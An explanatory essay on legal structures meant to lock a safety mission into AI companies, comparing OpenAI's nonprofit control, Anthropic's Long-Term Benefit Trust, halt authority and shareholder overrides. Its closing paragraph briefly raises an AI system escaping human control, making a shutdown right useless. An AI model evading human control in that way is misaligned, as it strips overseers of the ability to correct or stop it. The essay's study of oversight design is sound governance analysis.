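# Governance structures proposed to lock a safety mission into an AI company

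## How a company can be bound to a purpose

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to keep a company to a stated purpose even when its owners or managers would rather drop it. Two leading AI developers have built one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and still has a nonprofit at its head. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023 Anthropic gave a body of outside trustees the power to elect part of its board, and it kept that body when it went public on 19 November 2026. Both companies have promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and they need very large sums from investors who expect a return.

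When Anthropic announced the trustees, it argued that a lock was needed because the general public has no contract with a company. Customers, workers and suppliers do, so they can bargain for terms that reflect the harm its conduct does them. Anthropic expects ordinary company law to protect outsiders less well as a company's effects on them grow, and it thinks AI may affect them more than any earlier technology. Whether anyone should rely on a restraint that a company writes for itself depends on what the available legal mechanisms can do.

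### Who decides what in a Delaware corporation

Both companies are Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Shareholders elect the directors, who act together as a board. The board manages the company or supervises the people who do, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent, but shareholders do not give orders. A law textbook on the H2O platform describes the idea that shareholders run the business as a common misconception. If shareholders dislike what a board is doing, their main recourse is to elect a different one.

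Someone who manages something on behalf of others has a fiduciary duty to put those others' interests first. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, divides it into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders and taking no private advantage. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding, and courts step in only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors who had no conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

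An ordinary board has a good deal of room to hold back a dangerous product, since it can argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders too. But it may not treat public safety as an end in itself. According to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), case law requires directors of a traditional corporation to seek long-term value for shareholders and lets them consider other people only as a means to that.

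The certificate of incorporation is the founding legal document of a Delaware corporation. It states the company's purpose, creates its classes of shares and can replace many of the default rules. A share normally carries both a claim on the company's money and a vote, but the certificate can separate them. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, the certificate may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. It may also give some directors more votes than others or assign powers of the board to someone else. Changing the certificate ordinarily takes a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval, so a promise in the certificate is harder to drop than one in a board resolution.

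### Three vehicles

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and nobody has a claim on its surplus. A nonprofit parent controls a for-profit company, usually by appointing the company's directors. The parent's own directors must pursue its charitable purpose and use its assets for that purpose, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they do not. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions so that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose.

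The charitable duty binds the nonprofit parent. Directors of its subsidiary owe the duties that the subsidiary's own legal form imposes, and the parent has wide discretion over whether to intervene in the business. Weissman, writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because nothing shows it ever imposing its values on the business. This complaint is about how the nonprofit uses its legal power, and does not dispute that the power exists. It is also slightly overstated, since OpenAI's nonprofit board did once dismiss the chief executive.

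A public benefit corporation, or PBC, has shareholders and no limit on its profits. Delaware has offered the form since 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one public benefit. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

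The statute requires directors to balance competing interests but does not set how much weight each should get. Directors owe no duty under it to the people who are supposed to benefit. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duty if it is informed and disinterested and is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". At least every two years, the company must report its progress to shareholders, measured against standards the board chooses. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance.

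In July 2026, a court tested how much room this leaves in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that would raise two lenders' share of its common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the highest value reasonably available, under a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Greco and Guarnera report that the court held this rule does not apply to PBC directors, because a single-minded search for the best price is incompatible with balancing. The court dismissed the claim after the plaintiffs conceded that the directors were disinterested and challenged only their search for a better price. It left open whether judges might later review whether a board's balancing was reasonable.

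The ruling helps a board that wants to refuse a high offer from a buyer it distrusts. The same protection would presumably cover a disinterested board that considered safety carefully and then accepted such an offer. Anthropic concedes much of this, saying that the PBC form lets directors legally weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to weigh its interest.

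A purpose trust is meant to supply the missing accountability. Its trustees hold property for a stated aim, rather than for the benefit of particular people as in an ordinary trust. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, makes such a trust valid without any beneficiary, restricts its property to the intended use, and provides for an "enforcer" who can hold the trustees to the terms. Family businesses and others have used purpose trusts for some time. According to the Oregon State Bar (2025), their appeal is that the people making business decisions do not gain directly when profits rise.

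If the trust holds a voting share, the trustees must vote it for the purpose, but the company's directors take on no new duty. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted Anthropic's arrangement as its outside lawyers, describe how they and the company dealt with this gap. They kept the public benefit corporation form, which lets directors weigh the mission, and added a purpose trust with a matching purpose, which elects some of those directors and can remove them.

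### What a lock has to withstand

Investors are the most obvious source of pressure. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. Musk offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

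Leadership can exert just as much pressure, because a chief executive may be harder to replace than the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but only briefly, according to Asianet Newsable. Altman is chief executive today, and OpenAI has since reworked its board.

Competition also puts pressure on a company's safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models more reluctant to answer dangerous questions, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in the same Associated Press report, wonders whether that will last when they compete with open Chinese models that probably answer anything. This pressure may be the hardest to guard against, because it can weaken safeguards without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic argues that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models and that commercial success pays for them. A board that accepts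 this argument can loosen a safeguard in the belief that doing so serves the mission.

### Three proposed features

People who want a stronger lock than the standard vehicles provide have proposed three additions to them. The first is a limit on profit, such as a profit cap, which limits how much an investor can receive and sends everything above that amount to the nonprofit. An investor who has reached the cap has no further financial reason to push for growth. However, the cap also makes it harder to raise capital.

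A company can also entrench a provision, so that shareholders can change it only by a large majority or with the consent of a named body. This stops shareholders from easily removing the provision, but it also makes mistakes in it hard to correct. Anthropic gave the risk of such mistakes as its reason for letting a large enough majority of shareholders change its trustees' powers without the trustees' agreement.

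The remaining proposal is to give a group of independent trustees halt authority, the power to directly stop a company action such as the release of a model or a training run, the long computation that produces one. Delaware law appears to leave room for this, since a certificate of incorporation may assign board powers to other people. Halt authority and appointment power both get described as "control", but appointment power, the power to elect and remove directors, influences the company's actions only through those directors.

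### A board of seven

In a hypothetical company with seven board seats, an outside body holds a special share that elects four directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The chief executive plans to release a model on Friday, but the outside body thinks it is dangerous.

A body that chooses four of a company's seven directors cannot itself forbid a release. It can try to persuade those four, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and have to make up their own minds. If all four agree, they can stop the release or dismiss the chief executive without the other three, because by default a majority of all the seats makes a quorum and a majority of the directors present decides.

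If one of the four disagrees, the motion to stop the release fails by three votes to four. The body can remove the dissenter without giving a reason, and no other shareholder can prevent it. But it must then find a successor and the board must meet again, by which time Friday may have passed. The motion also fails, by three votes to three, if one of the four is absent. A tie blocks the release if the company's rules require the board to approve it, but not if management can release models on its own authority and the board must vote to stop it.

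A body that chooses four of a company's seven directors has limited power even when all four agree with it. It cannot remove the other three directors or rewrite the certificate of incorporation on its own. If the certificate requires five votes for a decision, the four directors cannot approve it alone. Unless the body has a right to information, it may not learn of a model release until afterwards.

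If the same body had halt authority instead of its four seats, it could stop Friday's release with one decision. But it could not replace the chief executive or change the company's strategy, and it might face the same choice a month later with the next model. Neither power has much effect if its holders are unwilling to use it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at present

OpenAI's structure for locking in its mission is a nonprofit parent above a public benefit corporation (PBC). The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and OpenAI states that the two have the same mission. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists an exclusive power to remove directors, but the campaigners at Not For Private Gain describe that power as non-exclusive. The company's certificate goes further than PBC law on safety and security. According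 to a 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice, the board must consider only the mission on those issues and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a product. Because many of the same people could sit on both boards, the Delaware Department of Justice required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

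Anthropic combines a PBC with a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake. Anthropic says the Trust selects directors and advises the company, so it has appointment power but no general authority to order a halt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. According to the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the Trust elects three of seven directors through its single Class T share, and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can neither seat nor remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Press reports usually simplify this arrangement by saying that the Trust elects a majority of the board. Through their company, Founder LLC, the founders also hold one Class F share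 with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the other 49.9% belongs to the owners of Class A shares, which the public can buy.

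## The case for binding limits: a power to halt, fixed terms and capped profit

People who want limits that no insider can undo argue mostly from promises OpenAI made about itself. When it announced its founding in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders were thinking of Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Sam Altman wrote in a May 2015 email, reproduced in the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should get there first.

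The nonprofit set out its principles for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the OpenAI Charter of 2018. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the Charter, it states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also makes a commitment that critics call "stop and assist": if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The stated reason is that a race in the last stages of development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

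This promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company would settle the details case by case, and it gives only an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It would presumably also judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is in tension with the promise.

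A statement of principles on a website has little legal force on its own, but OpenAI's Charter gained some after the company set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to the follow-up letter that Not for Private Gain (2025) published in May. OpenAI said in 2019 that no existing legal structure that it knew of struck the right balance. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had not become a public benefit corporation because it needed to write its own rules, which were a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. OpenAI's critics later tried to defend those rules.

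### What the critics asked for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit turned to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The following April, more than thirty people and organisations signed the letter *Not for Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, several law professors and ten people who had worked at OpenAI. They made six demands:

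1. The people who lead OpenAI should owe a fiduciary duty to the mission.
2. Every other goal, including profit and winning the race to AGI, should rank below the mission.
3. At a minimum, the attorneys general, the directors and parties with a special interest should be able to enforce that duty.
4. Investors' profits should stay capped, with the excess used "exclusively and directly to benefit humanity".
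5. OpenAI should keep its stop-and-assist promise.
6. AGI itself should belong to the nonprofit, or to a similar body whose only responsibility is to see that people use it responsibly.

Altman had already described most of these safeguards to Congress in May 2023, when he cited the profit caps, the directors' duty to the mission and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI as reasons to trust OpenAI's unusual structure. But the signatories observed that management had tried to remove the safeguards anyway, so they also asked for a board with the independence, expertise, staff, budget and information to resist such attempts.

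Twelve former employees made a similar case that month in a court brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the brief accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The judge declined to accept it because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. His stake makes it harder to dismiss the brief as self-interested, though it does not strengthen the legal argument.

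*The OpenAI Files*, a report that two watchdog groups released in June 2025, is more useful as a record of complaints than as a design for governance. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents the report as evidence that restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations. The report's central demand, quoted by AI News, is that AI companies be held, and hold themselves, to exceptionally high standards. In August 2025 the advocacy group Encode publicised another open letter, whose signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including some about the profit caps and the Charter and one about the operating agreement, which OpenAI had never published.

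### Why a promise is not enough

One of the two main premises of the argument for a strict lock is that the temptation to drop a safety commitment grows with the stakes. A small laboratory gives up little by promising to limit its profits or step aside for a rival, but if it comes close to building AGI, the promise could cost its investors more than any existing company is worth. Altman accepted a version of this in 2021, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody should want an incentive to maximise profit indefinitely with systems this powerful.

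The other premise is that promises made early are easy to break later unless somebody outside the company can enforce them. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if it did not restructure, according to Fortune (2026), which gave it a financial reason to abandon its old structure. No outsider had a clear right to demand the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI had promised to a team working on AGI safety, and *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that OpenAI never delivered it.

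Changes in OpenAI's wording are weaker evidence. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI cut its stated mission to a single sentence in 2024 and dropped the mention of safety. The Tufts scholar Alnoor Ebrahim takes this as evidence that the company chose profit over safety. But the remaining sentence closely matches the purpose in the nonprofit's 2020 articles of incorporation, so the cut did not change what the law required. The stop-and-assist promise may be a better example. index.vn reports that OpenAI left it out of a newer set of principles published in 2026. The attorneys general had required the operating company to adopt the Charter only months before. However, as Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the company's certificate.

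### A specification

These advocates' demands fit together into a complete lock, although no single advocate has drafted all of it and some parts are much more detailed than others.

The power to halt would belong to people whose only duty is to the mission. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped to organise the letters, told the podcast host Wiblin (2025), in *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, that the nonprofit could stop an unsafe release under the 2019 structure because it managed the business directly. A nonprofit that can only appoint directors could not, and replacing them might not help. Not for Private Gain argues that PBC directors have the same duty to balance competing interests no matter who elected them, so a new board might conclude that the law required the same decision as the old one. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* suggests that this is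 one reason investors were more comfortable with the looser arrangement.

The holders of this power would also need some independence from the company. The April letter calls for a majority of the nonprofit's board to have no direct or indirect personal interest in the business. By November, Not for Private Gain was also concerned about overlap, since almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's. These directors have to review, on behalf of the mission, decisions they have already approved for the business. Independence is meant to stop the nonprofit from acting as a "rubber stamp", which Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says it has already become.

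Those who hold the power to halt a release would use their own judgement about when to do so. Not for Private Gain welcomed a term that lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow its release. Without such a term, managers could avoid a halt by setting thresholds that no model crosses. The drawback is that the holders of this power have no rule to cite when investors ask why they blocked a profitable product. The only trigger proposed for stopping development altogether is the one in OpenAI's Charter, and Not for Private Gain has asked the company to disclose how it would apply that trigger.

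The holders would need regular reports on anything that might conflict with the mission, and prompt, detailed answers to their questions, because otherwise management would decide what they know. They would also need their own staff. OpenAI had thousands of employees and a valuation of $300 billion when the signatories wrote their April letter, and Not for Private Gain argues that part-time directors can't realistically oversee such a company alone. It asks for full-time staff and outside experts, and for written records made at the time of each important decision, which would let the attorneys general check whether the committee had considered only the mission.

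The advocates say least about pay. Their demands seem to imply that the holders should draw a fixed salary from the nonprofit and own no shares in the company, but the letters do not state this. The advocates are clearer that shareholders should not be able to dismiss directors for caring too much about the mission. Not for Private Gain objects to a term that lets a two-thirds vote of OpenAI's shareholders remove some of the company's directors. The attorneys general would police the holders themselves. The April letter calls for the removal of any director who undermined the integrity of the board's decision on restructuring.

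The entrenched provisions would include the priority of the mission, the Charter with its stop-and-assist promise, and the nonprofit's powers, which the May letter says must be "durable and protected from amendment or dilution". Entrenchment is meant to prevent a later board from giving up the safeguards one at a time. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, also propose that the certificate specify in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Because the certificate is public, investors could not later claim that they had not been warned.

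Somebody independent would have to enforce these limits. Dorff and Whitmer suggest the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. As of May 2025, Not for Private Gain could find no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit. Whitmer conceded that the law's balancing requirement might allow the certificate to put only "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, and that shareholders could challenge even that. OpenAI's certificate has since gone further on safety and security, but his warning about a challenge still applies.

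Profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which would also own any AGI. These two terms are meant to keep a few investors from owning most of what AGI produces. If AGI creates as much wealth as its developers expect, even a cap of a thousand times the original investment could leave most of that wealth to the public.

A claim on profits above a cap gives the nonprofit a financial interest in the company's success, a problem that advocates of the cap have noticed only in the arrangement that replaced it. In 2025 the nonprofit gave up its claim to above-cap profits and received shares, along with a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias the nonprofit towards speed. But the old claim would also have paid out only if the company became enormously profitable, though it was probably less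 harmful because it had no deadline.

### Could a lock preserve a mistake?

The people who write a binding limit cannot foresee the conditions in which it will operate. OpenAI (2025) argued this about its own profit cap, which it said made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. It also said in court that its structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff, because every major competitor could offer ordinary shares. On this view, a safety-minded company that cannot change its limits may lose to companies without them.

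*Not for Private Gain* replies that OpenAI's purpose is not to win. Its structure was always going to put it at a competitive disadvantage, and if an American company needs to build AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could help another American company do it. The letter does not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. It argues that OpenAI committed itself to a higher standard and should not escape it because of the pressure that standard was meant to withstand. Where there were signs that the structure was already failing, such as rushed safety tests, it calls for enforcing the commitment rather than removing it. It also argues that any real defect needs a narrow repair, and that there is no reason why simplifying the company's shares should require ending nonprofit control.

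This is a good reply when insiders break a sound rule, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do when the rule itself is wrong. OpenAI, for example, raised $130.5 million from donors as a pure nonprofit, far short of the billions it came to believe it needed. If its founders had permanently barred investors in 2015, OpenAI could not have adopted the 2019 structure that the critics want to protect.

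So a strong lock probably needs some way to change its terms, and the important question is who controls those changes. The critics do not oppose every amendment. Whitmer saw the restructuring as a chance to add protections that the Charter lacked, and Wiblin notes that the nonprofit, but not the business, could already revise the Charter. But leaving amendments to the nonprofit works only if its directors are independent of the business. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the board supported the restructuring and expected it to strengthen the nonprofit, so the critics wanted the attorneys general to have a say as well.

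## The case for a trust that chooses the board

Anthropic's designers let shareholders change the lock on the company's safety mission if enough of them agree, and they gave the trustees the power to fill board seats rather than to halt the company's work. The company set out its reasons in September 2023, and its outside lawyers followed with an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, gave his account the following May in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. All three accounts defend the design, and all come from people who worked for the company or advised it.

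### How the trustees get their power

Anthropic has had this idea since its founding, and it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the terms of its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its advisers used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan. When its third round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate to create Class T stock and issued all of it to the Trust. At first this stock carried a financial claim as well as the power to elect directors, though Morley and colleagues describe that claim as very small.

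The purpose trust that holds the stock has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must see that Anthropic balances shareholders' interests with its mission and the interests of other people it affects. A trustee who ignored shareholders would arguably breach the terms of the Trust.

Anthropic phased in the trustees' power. On a board of five, they could at first elect one director, then two, then three. Each increase depended on time or on how much money the company had raised, and the trustees had to have a majority within four years. The certificate set the last increase for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and TIME reported that the trustees would be entitled to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November. Investors from the third round onwards also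 got a seat of their own.

Anthropic says it chose the delay because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company works best when few people have to agree. It expects checks on its power to matter more as it matures and its effects on society grow.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a search lasting a year. They were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
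- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development nonprofit Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US

Since then the serving trustees have chosen their own successors, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital does. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the lawyers' account mentions no company veto. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say the short terms make trustees answer frequently to their peers. Short terms could also make it easy for a majority to drop a difficult colleague.

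The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They are entitled to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, and they can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

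### Why the trustees choose directors

Shareholders elect a company's directors and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic argues that this pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, even in a public benefit corporation. The power to appoint directors was meant to make the Trust "a different kind of stockholder", so that directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to take the public's interests seriously.

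Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, and did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by foreign states, rather than put speed to market above everything else. Choosing directors is a reasonable way to do this, because the board appoints the chief executive and can decide what to reward.

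This explains why trustees should appoint directors, but it doesn't really explain why they shouldn't also have the power to call a halt. One possible reason is that most of the first trustees ran other organisations and might have struggled to judge the test results for each new model. But without that power, when commercial pressure is strongest, trustees must rely on directors they chose earlier. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a release is safe.

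Directors elected by the trustees owe shareholders the same fiduciary duties as the rest of the board does, and Israel described their freedom to put safety ahead of profit as "a flexibility, not a mandate". These shared duties probably reassure investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that some traditional investors are alarmed that "this body of random people" might move the company against shareholders' interests. But the duties also limit the trustees' influence. TIME concluded that the directors they elect would in practice face similar incentives to everyone else on the board. That slightly overstates the similarity, because only the trustees can remove these directors without cause, and public benefit corporation law gives directors wide discretion in balancing competing interests. How much the incentives differ depends on whether directors believe the trustees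 would ever use their removal power.

### Why shareholders can override the trustees

Anthropic wanted to be able to correct mistakes in the design without making the Trust easy to undo when the stakes were high. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make changes that materially affect the Trust. Two of these are agreement between the trustees and the shareholders, and agreement between the trustees and the company's directors. The trustees and directors can make changes together only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board, probably because the trustees would then be negotiating with directors they had chosen.

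A large majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this override a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. The majority needed grows over time (from 75% to 85% of the votes on one route in the 2024 certificate) because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake later.

The best independent defence of this choice comes from two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. People usually worry that mission guardians will do too little under pressure from investors and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission. They think this happened at OpenAI in 2023 and earlier at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Investors could not remove the guardians at either company.

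They expect the override to work mainly as a deterrent. Trustees who know that shareholders can remove them will avoid a confrontation that could destroy the company. If they don't, shareholders can end the Trust and remove its directors. Jesse Fried expects guardians to "push things in a certain direction" but to back off if investors really object (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

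The evidence for this design is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests, and Anthropic is the only one with an override. Fried himself says it is untested, and that 10 or 15 years of success might persuade others to copy it. The design also has drawbacks even when it works. Having to get the trustees or their directors to agree can slow a company in a fast-moving business, and Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

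### Could the events at OpenAI happen at Anthropic?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they could take a step that seemed likely to wipe out most of the company's value. Anthropic's directors, including those the trustees elect, do have duties to shareholders, so TIME inferred that they probably could not do anything as drastic.

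Amodei's weaker claim, that Anthropic's checks and balances make such an event "much harder", is easier to defend. A fiduciary duty to shareholders does not prevent a board from dismissing its chief executive. Boards of ordinary companies do it regularly, and a public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom than most. The duty does rule out dismissing him without regard to what happens to shareholders afterwards. It would not stop employees from threatening to leave, which was a large part of the pressure on OpenAI's board. Israel's answer was safer in November 2023 than it would be later, because the trustees had not yet elected any directors.

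### Is the Trust powerless?

Three days before TIME published Israel's account, Zach Stein-Perlman challenged the design from the other side in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI companies, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

His main concern was the override. Anthropic had said it required "sufficiently large supermajorities" but had given no figures. If a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held most of the shares, they might reach the threshold easily. They might not even have to vote, since the threat could be enough to deter the trustees from opposing them. Fried and Reiter later praised this same deterrent.

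Stein-Perlman also worried that a term letting the company, and shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, "enforce" the Trust might be a way to take control of it. He complained that outsiders could not check the terms because Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, the contract that contains them. He could imagine no good reason for withholding it unless the details were weak. He accepted that somebody else might need power over the trustees.

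Some replies disputed the word "powerless". On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Cullen argued that a power with legal and political limits is still a power. He would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from doing its job, for instance by a simple majority vote, and he put the chance of that below 5%. He compared the trustees to an American president, whose veto Congress can override. Another commenter, Larks, answered that a president is powerless to veto anything if the other party has a disciplined supermajority. Cullen accepted that this could be true of a particular veto, but not of the office in general. Stein-Perlman maintained that the trustees were "very subordinate" to investors and could not do much.

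The weakest part of Stein-Perlman's case was his inference from secrecy, since Anthropic's silence alone does not show whether the terms are weak or strong. Zachary Brown suggested on the same forum that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms from people who feared a repeat of the chaos at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence, so it did not seem to be hiding that independence.

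Some of the criticism weakened as new facts emerged. Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards an override. That removed the most obvious danger, but it was still unclear who held the votes and whether that could change. The enforcement term also turned out to be less worrying than it looked. It makes the company and long-standing shareholders the enforcers that Delaware's purpose trust law allows. Someone independent told Stein-Perlman that the term was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, although Stein-Perlman had not verified this.

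Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's certificate from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* disclosed the voting thresholds and showed that changing the Trust's powers in the certificate also required the votes of three-quarters of the board. On a board of five, the trustees' three directors could therefore block such a change. Stein-Perlman warned that he was not an expert in company law and that the unpublished Trust Agreement might offer a way round these protections, but in a comment on the post he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". By then he was also concerned that Matheny and Christiano, whom he regarded as the Trust's two AI safety experts, had left without being replaced.

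One proposed fix was to make the override depend on more people. Ebenezer Dukakis, another forum commenter, suggested weighting each shareholder's vote by the square root or the logarithm of their holding. Under the square-root rule, an investor with 100 times as many shares as an employee would have only 10 times as many votes. He noted that large investors could defeat the rule by splitting their shares among shell companies, unless shares lost their votes when they changed hands. That restriction would be awkward for a company that hoped to sell shares to the public.

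Fried, who defends the trust, and Stein-Perlman, who criticises it, both expect the trustees to give way when enough shareholders strongly object. This may not matter much if the trustees want a few more weeks of testing, but it matters a great deal if they think development should stop for months or years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Lab Watch post argued that such a pause would amount to leaving the race to build AGI, and that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions if they thought the trustees could impose one. Another replied that the companies may have thought a pause unlikely, and that investors often accept some risk of losing everything when the expected return is high. If so, the investments are only weak evidence that the trustees couldn't impose a pause.

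## The case that private structures do not hold, and what older companies show

Voting thresholds protect a mission only if votes decide what a company does. Sceptics of private governance doubt that votes still do so once enough money is at stake. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made this argument in Harvard Business Review in December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI took Altman back. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks a company that is serious about a social purpose has to restrain its executives as well as its investors. He accepts that someone might find a watertight way to do this, but so far "no corporate planner has come up with one".

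Matteo Gatti sets out Tallarita's reasons in a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. The people who planned OpenAI's structure had made large investments, so they had little incentive to rule out the pursuit of profit completely. Their rules also bound the company but not its staff. Investors had no formal say at OpenAI, yet Microsoft could offer to hire Altman and his colleagues, which Tallarita likens to buying the company without paying its shareholders. He also expects investors to prefer competitors that are vaguer about whether they will make a profit, so even a perfect restriction would put a company at a disadvantage.

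Tallarita also raises an objection specific to AI. No contract can foresee everything, so company law gives somebody the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A board can use that right to close a factory, but the right to switch off an AI system could be useless once the system has escaped human control. This is a serious objection, but it applies just as much to a government that acts too late, so it is a reason for companies and governments alike to act early.

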